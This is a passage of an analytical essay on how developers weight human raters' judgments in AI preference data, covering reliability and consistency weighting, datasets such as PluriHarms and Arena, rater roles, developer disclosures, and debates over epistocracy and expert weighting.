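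Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They describe a person's behavior as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes any mistakes. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because for every reasonable account of a person, there is another of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite and reliably acts against it.

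Their proof assumes an observer who can already predict the person's behavior perfectly, so collecting more labels wouldn't help. Suppose a rater consistently calls blunt replies unsafe. She may hold a stricter standard than others, or she may mistake bluntness for hostility. Her labels would be the same in either case, even on repeated items.

The result is less discouraging in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Those assumptions can separate error from disagreement, but they have to come from outside the labels.

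### Test questions that nobody contests

Gold questions are one way to help tell error from sincere disagreement. When raters are scored only on uncontested items, both groups of careful raters in the table reach 95% and get equal weights, while the guesser gets 59% and the "safe" clicker 70%. Fleisig and colleagues recommend unambiguous test questions like these, along with metadata such as time spent on a task. They also note that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons, so a single failure is weak evidence.

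Uncontested items are hard to identify. An obvious method is to use items on which five randomly chosen raters all agreed. In the 80/20 example, all five labels match the majority's answer on 77% of the uncontested items, but also on 27% of the contested ones, often because few or no minority raters saw them. About 19% of the gold questions would therefore be contested. Careful minority raters would score 78% on the gold questions and get a weight of 1.26, less than half of the majority's 2.94. Requiring agreement within each group separately would remove nearly all of the contested items, but the developer would first have to know which groups to check.

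Using such a score to weight a person's labels on every item also assumes that people who answer easy questions carefully are equally good at contested ones. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a study of aggression in gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labeled the tweets differently from graduate students. Few people with that experience work on general crowdsourcing platforms, so a majority vote would go against them. If the developer left such tweets out of the gold questions, these annotators would score no higher than anyone else. If the developer included them and treated the majority's answers as correct, the people who probably understood the tweets best would get the lowest scores.

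## Whose views gain or lose in real datasets?

The careful minority in the 80/20 example lost influence because its answers differed from the majority's. A developer could instead score raters by how consistent they are with themselves, but this can also favor one viewpoint. In one dataset of harm ratings, the raters who counted as consistent were also much stricter about harm.

### Consistency and strictness

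*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings don't reflect a stable preference. People with no opinion still give a number when asked for one, and others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The paper tests this on PRISM and on the dataset introduced in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

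A pair of similar items counted as inconsistent if the same person had scored them at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers expected one prompt to score higher. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart.

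To see how inconsistency relates to harm judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure, on PluriHarms only. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same person's ratings in a random set of prompts of equal size.

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random set. A low ratio means they give similar ratings to prompts on the same theme.

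The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Across individuals, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half the gap, about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13 points as the effect of filtering.

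The researchers also simulated a small project in which they drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure appears to add the two sets of changes together.

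That is still a large effect for a rule that isn't based on anyone's views about harm. Because the remaining raters are stricter, most of the changed verdicts probably went from harmless to harmful, and a model trained on them would presumably refuse more requests.

### Do consistent raters just score everything high?

The "consistent" raters may look consistent only because they answer near the top of the scale, where there is little room to vary. The ratio accounts for the simplest case, in which someone rates everything between 90 and 100. Their variance is small within a theme but also small overall, so the ratio need not be low.

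Strictness can still lower the ratio in a less obvious way. Suppose two people use only the scores 10 and 90, and both would repeat every answer if asked again.

| Rater | All prompts scored 90 | Self-harm prompts scored 90 | Average rating | Inconsistency ratio for self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 90% | 74 | 0.56 |
| Permissive | 20% | 50% | 26 | 1.56 |

Both raters are always consistent, yet the permissive one has almost three times the ratio of the strict one. The strict rater treats nearly all self-harm prompts alike, while the permissive rater calls half of them harmful and the rest harmless. Raters have plenty of reason to make such distinctions in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues wrote prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful and chose mostly borderline ones.

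Part of the −0.65 correlation could therefore reflect whether people judge a request by its topic or by its details. A direct test would compare people's average harm ratings with how often they repeat their own answers, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Weighting by the ratio favors strict raters under either explanation, but the explanation affects how a developer can justify the weighting, since it would remove noise in one case and a considered view about harm in the other.

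### What a demographic audit would miss

Ghafouri and colleagues could also hardly predict people's inconsistency from their background. They tried race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of online toxicity and three psychological factors. None had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level, and adding them all barely reduced the unexplained variation. The ratio varied much more between themes than between people, so someone could be consistent about one kind of harm and inconsistent about another. The analysis covered 97 raters, which is too few to rule out small effects.

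Together, the two findings mean that a weighting rule can favor a viewpoint without favoring any demographic group. Suppose half of 100 raters are strict and half permissive, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. If a rule gives strict raters a weight of 1.5 and permissive raters a weight of 1, the strict half has 60% of the total weight, but women still have 50%. Critics of giving competent voters more votes often object that some demographic groups would gain at the expense of others. An audit that checked only for that problem would miss the shift toward strict raters. To catch it, the developer would have to compare raters' weights with their average ratings.

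### When identity predicts the labels

People's backgrounds predict their ratings only weakly in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues found that men and more educated or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who used social media more or had more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ones. Traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model let traits interact, so that education, for example, could matter more for some people than for others. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which limits how much any fact about the raters could explain.

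Guessing a group's weight from its opinions is risky. Women's inconsistency ratios were, if anything, slightly higher than men's, even though their higher harm ratings might have suggested lower ones.

A person's own past ratings predict their views much better than these traits do. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to predict individuals' ratings of 50 prompts. Its average error was 26 points with no examples, 25 points when given the group's average ratings of the other 100 prompts, and 20 points when given the individual's own ratings of those 100 prompts instead. People's ratings are inconsistent, but they must still contain a good deal of stable individual opinion, and a weight that treats inconsistency as an absence of opinion would discard some of it.

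*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) had already shown that annotators' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. DICES, a dataset from 2023, contains safety ratings of conversational AI from a demographically varied pool of raters. PluriHarms adds a deliberate focus on prompts that divide people. It also has every rater judge every prompt, which makes it easier to tell whether ratings differ because of the raters or because of the prompts.

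### Different pools of raters

Datasets can differ more from each other than demographic groups differ within a single dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets of human and other feedback. For each dataset, they trained a small network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, had a language model describe these differences, and estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

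On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. But annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built to train a helpful and harmless assistant, penalized complying with violent or illegal requests, which lowered the chance by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena users strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM participants disliked.

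Developers often combine such datasets. If most of the comparisons came from Arena, a method that scores raters against the most common answer would tend to mark HH-RLHF annotators as unreliable about refusals, and if most came from HH-RLHF, it would tend to mark Arena users as unreliable instead. The developers' choice of how much data to take from each source would therefore determine which raters the method treated as competent.

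These contrasts don't necessarily come from the raters' values, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and responses. For example, in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked.

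Preferences also vary within a pool of annotators. Most Community Alignment annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. If annotators were weighted by an agreement score, that preference could reduce their influence even on questions unrelated to formatting.

The same person may also judge differently under different working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing work could change which responses raters reward. Suppose rested raters prefer a firm reply to a soothing one 60% of the time, while strained raters do so 40% of the time. If strained raters supply three quarters of the comparisons, the soothing reply wins 55% of the time, and collecting more data under the same conditions won't change that.

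This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling rather than from comparing chatbot responses. Preference datasets also rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day, so outside researchers have little data for testing it.

### Accuracy tests that screen viewpoints

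Some raters lose all their influence before the project starts because they fail an entrance test. The documentation for FACET, a set of 32,000 images that Meta built to check computer vision models for bias, is unusually open about this screening. FACET's annotators labeled people's occupations, perceived skin tone, perceived gender presentation and other attributes. Asked in the documentation whether any perspectives would be harmful to include, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023), in *FACET*, name those of annotators with a clear bias. They say they screened out such annotators by accepting only people with high accuracy on the training tasks.

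The training tasks were gold questions, so the same test measured skill and removed unwanted perspectives. These two purposes rarely conflict for a question such as whether a photo shows a guitarist. But Gustafson and colleagues also applied an accuracy threshold to perceived skin tone, which they describe as subjective. They collected three annotations of it for each person pictured, partly because an annotator's own skin tone can affect how they see someone else's. An annotator who saw skin tones differently from whoever wrote the answer key could fail the test without being careless or prejudiced.

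Gustafson and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of annotators from six regions, but pass rates on the training differed by region. An accuracy threshold can therefore undo a deliberate attempt at balance. The test didn't necessarily remove regional viewpoints, since familiarity with the task or with English could also explain the different pass rates.

The question that Gustafson and colleagues were answering comes from *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting how a dataset's creators chose and treated their annotators. Its example describes a project on online toxicity whose creators wanted to favor people who had directly experienced harassment. They picked several tweets they all considered unambiguously toxic and rejected anyone who didn't label them that way. Their test also screens out a viewpoint, but they say which one they meant to exclude and how they identified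 it, so a reader can object to either choice.

Other projects select annotators for agreement. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) began with 27 trained undergraduate annotators. Its creators warned that pushing for agreement can suppress natural differences in moral judgment, and they encouraged annotators not to ignore their own beliefs. They then chose five of the 27 to label the rest of the corpus, partly for how well they agreed with the others, so the other 22 had no say in how the remaining comments were labeled.

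*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers manage annotation, found that the most common way to filter annotators was to require a record of completed tasks and a high acceptance rate (26% of cases), followed by qualification tests (18%). An acceptance rate reflects what previous employers thought of a worker's answers. If one of them rejected careful but unusual answers, the worker could be shut out of later projects whose developers never see those answers.

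### From a rater's weight to a model's behavior

Most of these studies examine only the labels. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) also compares models trained separately on feedback from different groups. The model trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than the one trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were higher after training on feedback from liberals than from conservatives, and from White raters than from Black raters. Effects on one measure did not always extend to others; training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, did not significantly change emotional awareness.

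Group differences can therefore show up in what a trained model writes. But giving one group all the weight and another none is the most extreme reweighting possible. A reliability method that changes a group's share from 20% to 15% should have a smaller effect, and the experiment doesn't measure how much smaller.

Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena comparisons in which users had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal. Training a reward model on the altered data raised its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%. Its other scores did not fall significantly. Reversing the labels also moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on the rating scale Arena uses to rank them.

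This worked well as a safety measure, and the reasons for it were explicit, but it also made the affected users' votes push the model away from the answers they had chosen. Most reliability methods shift influence less explicitly, and few studies report whose preferences the trained model follows less as a result. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

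The missing experiment, which would not be especially difficult, is to train two models on the same comparisons, one with equal weights and one with reliability weights, and test both on unseen comparisons from the raters whose weight fell. Cao and colleagues had much of what they needed for this when they trained on MultiPref, which identifies its raters. But the gains they report on MultiPref are win rates from an AI judge, which can rise even if the raters who lost weight like the reweighted model less.

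## Are raters assistants, witnesses or representatives?

Whether a developer has wronged raters who like a model less after reweighting depends on why it asked for their judgments. A publisher that hires proofreaders to apply its house style owes them no say over the style, but a polling company that discounted people for unusual opinions would be doing its job badly.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for following raters' judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind InstructGPT. Under extension, raters are assistants who apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who think a rater got an item wrong can overrule the rater. Under evidence, raters are witnesses whose answers give designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct,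 or about public opinion, such as whether most people find a joke offensive. Under authority, raters are representatives. Their decision gives designers a reason to act, even if the designers still think it mistaken, because of who the raters are and not how likely they are to be right.

Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had already urged developers to choose between "prescriptive" annotation, in which raters apply one belief specified in the guidelines, and "descriptive" annotation, which records raters' own beliefs. Prescriptive annotation corresponds roughly to extension, and descriptive annotation to evidence about public opinion. Coyne adds two roles, the expert who testifies about a fact and the panel entitled to decide.

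### What each role implies for weights

Coyne writes mostly about how to select, instruct and check raters, but the implications for weights follow fairly directly.

If raters are assistants who extend the designers' judgment, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said, so raters who agree with them more often should get more weight. Raters who disagree are worse assistants, whether they do so out of carelessness or on principle. If raters are witnesses who provide evidence about facts, they should be weighted by accuracy. The log-odds formula can be the same, but accuracy now means agreement with the facts, and the designers' answer key is a good substitute only if the designers know those facts. A developer who scores physicians against answers written by engineers is treating the physicians as assistants.

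When raters serve as evidence of public opinion, the usual weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Giving people less weight for disagreeing would distort the opinion the developer is trying to measure. Coyne adds that the reward model should learn the percentages and not only the winning answer, since a split such as 60–40 is the result the developer wants. A developer could also ask raters to predict what most people think. Weighting raters by accuracy would then make sense again, with a survey providing the correct answers.

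If raters have authority as representatives, their judgments carry equal weight unless a moral argument supports different weights. Greater accuracy is not enough by itself, because representatives' standing doesn't depend on being right.

The table applies these rules to the earlier 80/20 example, in which careful minority raters make up 20% of the pool and disagree with the majority group on 40% of items. Suppose the minority group makes up 40% of the public.

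| Role | Basis for weights | Weight of a minority rater, if a majority rater has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extension, designers share the majority's view | Agreement with designers | 0.12 |
| Extension, designers share the minority's view | Agreement with designers | 8.1 |
| Evidence about facts | Accuracy | 0.12 or 8.1, depending on which group is right |
| Evidence about public opinion | Share of the population | 2.7 |
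| Authority | Equal standing | 1, in a pool that represents the public |

Weights can't fully make up for an unrepresentative pool of raters. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, 14 were under 35. If 40% of the target population were under 35, each of these 14 would get a weight of 0.54 and each of the five older contractors would get 2.28. The effective number of raters would fall from 19 to 12, and five people would represent everyone aged 35 and over.

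### Two policies from 2022

OpenAI treated the InstructGPT contractors mainly as assistants. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag sensitive text and rank outputs, compared the answers with their own, and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff on both tasks. If the researchers shared the majority's view, a careful minority rater from the table would agree with them only 59% of the time and would probably not have been hired. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, a switch that can be asked of an assistant but not of a witness.

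Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that they, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences. They suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. This makes little sense if raters are assistants who extend the developers' own judgment.

Their screening also asked candidates which cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. Coyne thinks this conflicts with extension because the designers were looking for knowledge they lacked. The question could still be coherent if they wanted to know what those groups find offensive. But then the agreement test worked against that aim, since a candidate could fail for noticing something the researchers had missed.

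Anthropic's policy was nearly the opposite. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful and did not filter them by agreement. The researchers favored crowdworkers who had varied and sophisticated conversations with the model, because they expected good writers to be good judges too. They dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference, gave the rest equal weight, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often, so some of the disagreement was probably noise that averaged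 out in training.

Coyne classifies this policy as evidence. He suspects that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases made the crowdworkers less independent, although Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. The small number of main contributors seems a bigger weakness. When the researchers drew up their list of preferred workers, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so the effective number of raters can't exceed about 31, however many others took part.

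Agreement checks can apply to political questions too. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, researchers hired 70 crowdworkers. The two groups at first disagreed about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization. The researchers replaced criteria they considered too simple, and accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of those they inspected. Agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90% over two months. Clearer criteria explain part of the rise, but the 90% rule also ensured that the researchers' approach to such topics would prevail.

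### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Developers now publish less about how they choose raters. Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, in *Decoding Alignment*. A few early reports described hiring and screening, but he found no such information for recent models. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Anthropic's statement that the training data for Claude 4 came partly from labeling services and paid contractors. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces a clause from the 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. In it, Anthropic confirms that workers on outside platforms still choose between outputs, and commits to fair pay and safe working conditions. Neither passage covers who qualifies or whether agreement affects how much a worker's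 judgments count.

OpenAI has published more about consulting the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses. A model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave, agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec. After internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

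The participants were therefore witnesses, whose views could inform the company but not bind it. So were the participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an exercise in which 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked statements about AI safety. OpenAI agreed only to consider the results and respond. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) came closer to giving participants authority, because a representative sample of US adults supplied the principles for training a model. But this was an experiment, which compared that model with one that used the principles Anthropic had written for Claude.

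### Which roles can a developer combine?

Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because representatives are not independent if the designers can remove or overrule them for disagreeing. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they aim at different standards, but they are compatible when the designers want to follow a standard other than their own. If a company wants its model to avoid whatever the public finds offensive, raters help it most by reporting public opinion, and the weights should restore the population's proportions.

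Of the three roles, witness and representative are the easiest to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. A developer could do something similar by screening out careless raters with test questions whose answers are undisputed, then giving each remaining rater one vote.

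The most objectionable combination is claiming a public mandate while weighting people by their agreement with the company. Suppose a company recruits a representative panel of 100 people, of whom 40 share its views on contested items and 60 hold the opposite views. If the company scores everyone on a test in which 40% of items are contested, each person in the first group gets a weight of 2.94 and each person in the second gets 0.36, as in the 80/20 example. The 40 then hold 84% of the total weight. The company could truthfully say that it consulted a representative panel, even though its own views decided the contested items.

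Coyne uses the term misattribution for this kind of mismatch between description and process, and warns that it can amount to "responsibility laundering". If the model causes harm, the company can point to the panel, and critics may blame people who had no power to prevent it. Chalkidis similarly complains that developers partly attribute a model's objectives to labelers' choices, although the developers' guidelines and training heavily shape those choices.

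InstructGPT's documentation does well by this standard because the researchers acknowledged their own role. OpenAI's later language is more doubtful, because *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, though participants couldn't overrule the company. Still, OpenAI disclosed the internal review in 2025, and it doesn't report weighting anyone by agreement.

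### Can paid workers hold authority?

Coyne accepts that nobody gains authority just by taking an annotation job. A group of raters might have it if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to their authority. One objection is that raters answer to the company that set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself.

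The comparison works only if raters are similarly independent. The obstacle is that a developer can usually drop raters, or lower their weights, because of how they answered. Pay isn't an obstacle, since jurors and legislators are paid too. To give a panel authority, the developer would have to guarantee its members' places and fix their weights before seeing any answers. The InstructGPT contractors had no such guarantee, and about 40 people, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, could hardly represent everyone the model might affect. The company's consent also gives only the company a reason to follow the panel, so users, who didn't consent, would need a different reason to accept the result.

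### Separating facts from values

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions, rather than choosing one role for all of it. He would let a company decide its model's tone, because the product belongs to the company. He thinks raters should act as accurate witnesses on medical dosages and provide evidence about community standards on offensive language. Representatives should decide whether a model takes a stance on political controversies, even those with a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election.

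But one comparison often mixes these dimensions. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a rater has to interpret the request, work out which principles apply, rank them if they conflict, and then choose an output. Suppose one answer gives an exact dose of a medicine, while another gives a range and urges the user to see a doctor. A pharmacist who prefers the second answer may think the exact dose is wrong, or may think it is right but value caution more. If the developer triples the pharmacist's weight because of their expertise, the pharmacist's preference for caution also counts three times as much.

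Judgments can be split into separate dimensions, up to a point. Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. *Safe RLHF* (2023) also separated the two, but its annotation team told the researchers that crowdworkers might struggle with "artificially decoupled" dimensions. The researchers wrote two guides to bring crowdworkers into line with the research team and, as with BeaverTails, required 90% agreement. Teaching raters how to separate the dimensions gave the designers more influence, which suits extension but undermines authority.

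A developer can also ask raters for one overall judgment and the reasons behind it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 15,000 criteria from OpenAI's 2025 exercise, in which participants rated criteria for what a good response should do or avoid and could add their own. In a follow-up study, people preferred the response that scored higher on these criteria a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria capture some but far from all of what drives people's choices. With data like these, a developer could give experts more weight on whether a response should cite particular evidence and give everyone equal weight on whether it should moralize.

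*CoVal* weights each criterion by multiplying its average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so a criterion that one of them wrote has only one rating and counts half as much as a ready-made one that 16 people rated equally highly. This is reasonable if participants are witnesses, because one person's rating is weak evidence of what the group thinks. Representatives could fairly object that their own proposals start at a disadvantage.

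After splitting annotation, the developer still has to combine the results. Suppose output A leads by 2 points on accuracy and output B leads by 1 point on inoffensiveness. If accuracy makes up a share α of the combined score, A wins when 2α > 1 − α, or when α is above one third. Coyne replies that any training method contains such a trade-off, and that one can again ask whether designers, evidence or representatives should settle it. That is fair, but someone has to settle it, and Chalkidis found that developers rarely specify how they resolve conflicts between objectives. The developer also decides which dimension a question belongs to. A company that classifies a political question as a matter of style can keep the decision for itself without lowering any rater's weight.

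## Does greater competence justify greater weight?

When raters judge a matter of fact, giving the accurate ones more weight makes the result more accurate. But many of the judgments that train a chatbot also concern values, and it is less clear that competent people should have a larger say over those. Political philosophers have debated much the same question about voters. They use "epistocracy" for any arrangement that gives more political power to people judged more competent. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among democratic theorists is that nobody can justify epistocracy, because reasonable people will disagree about who is competent and because competent people may share biases that make their decisions worse.

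### The case for unequal votes

John Stuart Mill wanted everyone to have a vote and better-educated people to have more than one. He expected this to produce better decisions, including for the uneducated. Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, calls this a modest form of epistocracy, since nobody loses the vote. Mill's scheme is also the closest political counterpart to a reliability weight. Under the log-odds rule, a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has over five times the weight of a rater with 0.6.

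In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) starts instead from the people who have to live with a decision. Suppose a jury convicts a defendant without regard to the evidence, on the basis of a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim. Enforcing the verdict would be wrong even if the defendant were guilty, because people who can take away someone's freedom owe that person a competent decision. Brennan calls this the competence principle and extends it to elections, because voters choose governments, which can also take away people's property, liberty and lives. He would require voters to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates, which he thinks almost anyone could pass with enough effort.

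Brennan claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others, not that experts should rule, so everyone who passes his exam gets one vote, however high their score. Applied to raters, his argument supports a minimum standard but not weights that rise with accuracy. Mill's argument could support rising weights, provided they improve decisions. Brennan admits that nobody knows whether his exam would improve decisions, and that a party in power might use it to exclude opponents. He suggests that a single US state try it first.

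### Weighting experts by their record

Risk analysts have better evidence. Since the 1980s they have used Roger Cooke's "classical model" to combine experts' estimates of quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate of every quantity. By the expert's own reckoning, the true value should have a 5% chance of lying below the low estimate, 50% of lying below the middle one and 95% of lying below the high one.
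2. Some of the quantities are calibration questions, the counterpart of gold questions. The analyst knows their true values or will soon learn them.
3. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability of a record as bad as theirs if the chances they stated were right. If seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, for example, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
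4. The analyst also gives a higher score for narrower ranges. Cooke calls this score informativeness, though it measures only how concentrated the estimates are.
5. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one study when tested on the same questions used to set them. Because that test favors performance weights, Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still did better in 26 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies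 with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

"Better" here means a higher product of the two scores. Equal weights had slightly better statistical accuracy on the new questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights still had the higher product because they gave much narrower ranges.

Performance weights also brought the middle estimates slightly closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues' figures imply that the typical error was about 13% larger with equal weights. Asking experts how uncertain they were made more difference. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while combining their full ranges gave a figure close to 200, with or without performance weights.

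### How well can a short test identify the best experts?

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the weights would perform on new questions. He checked 14 studies, leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant advantage across 40.

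Colson and Cooke object that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one forecaster gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. They have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favor the first forecaster by four to one. The combined forecast of heads rises to 68%, which scores poorly on the omitted tail. Leaving out a head instead lowers the forecast to 32%, which scores just as poorly on the omitted head.

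Another complaint concerns an older set of 45 studies, in which performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers had judged the weights by the same formula that produced them. A reanalysis that Colson and Cooke describe partly answers this. It compared only how close each weighting's middle estimate came to the true value, on questions that had not been used to set the weights, and performance weights came closer 74% of the time.

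Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the method, doubt that ten calibration questions can show who is well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,546 judgments. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Later, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when it should have done so in only two or three if experts differed only by luck.

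Experts differ by more than luck, but a short test can't reliably identify the best of them. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

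Raters face the same problem with gold questions. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.8 has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, and would look as good as a rater with a true accuracy of 0.9. One version of Cooke's method also gave all the weight to a single expert in about a third of the 33 studies, which may be acceptable when the question is how fast an ice sheet will melt.

### "Who made you boss?"

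As Brennan summarizes his position, the philosopher David Estlund agrees that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others do. But he denies that knowing more gives anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist may know what you should eat but has no right to force you to eat it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, since one can always ask the expert, "who made you boss?"

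Brennan thinks he avoids the fallacy because he only takes power away from the incompetent. But Estlund also holds that any basis for distributing political power has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably object to any particular exam. Suppose one candidate would help the economy and the other would protect civil liberties. Someone who cares far more about civil liberties could fairly ask why they should lose their vote for not knowing economics. Brennan grants, for the sake of argument, that this makes the exam unjust, but he thinks it is no more unjust than a minimum voting age, which also excludes some competent people.

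Estlund's other argument, the demographic objection, is that educated people may be more likely to have traits that distort their judgment and cancel out the benefits of education. Mulligan illustrates it with a presidential candidate who has worked in international finance. The experience would be useful in office, but a citizen could reasonably worry that people who acquire it on Wall Street tend to care less about social justice. Adjusting the extra votes so that each race and class got its fair share wouldn't remove the worry, because educated people might still be more likely to have distorting traits that nobody has noticed.

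### Why competent people may not judge better on average

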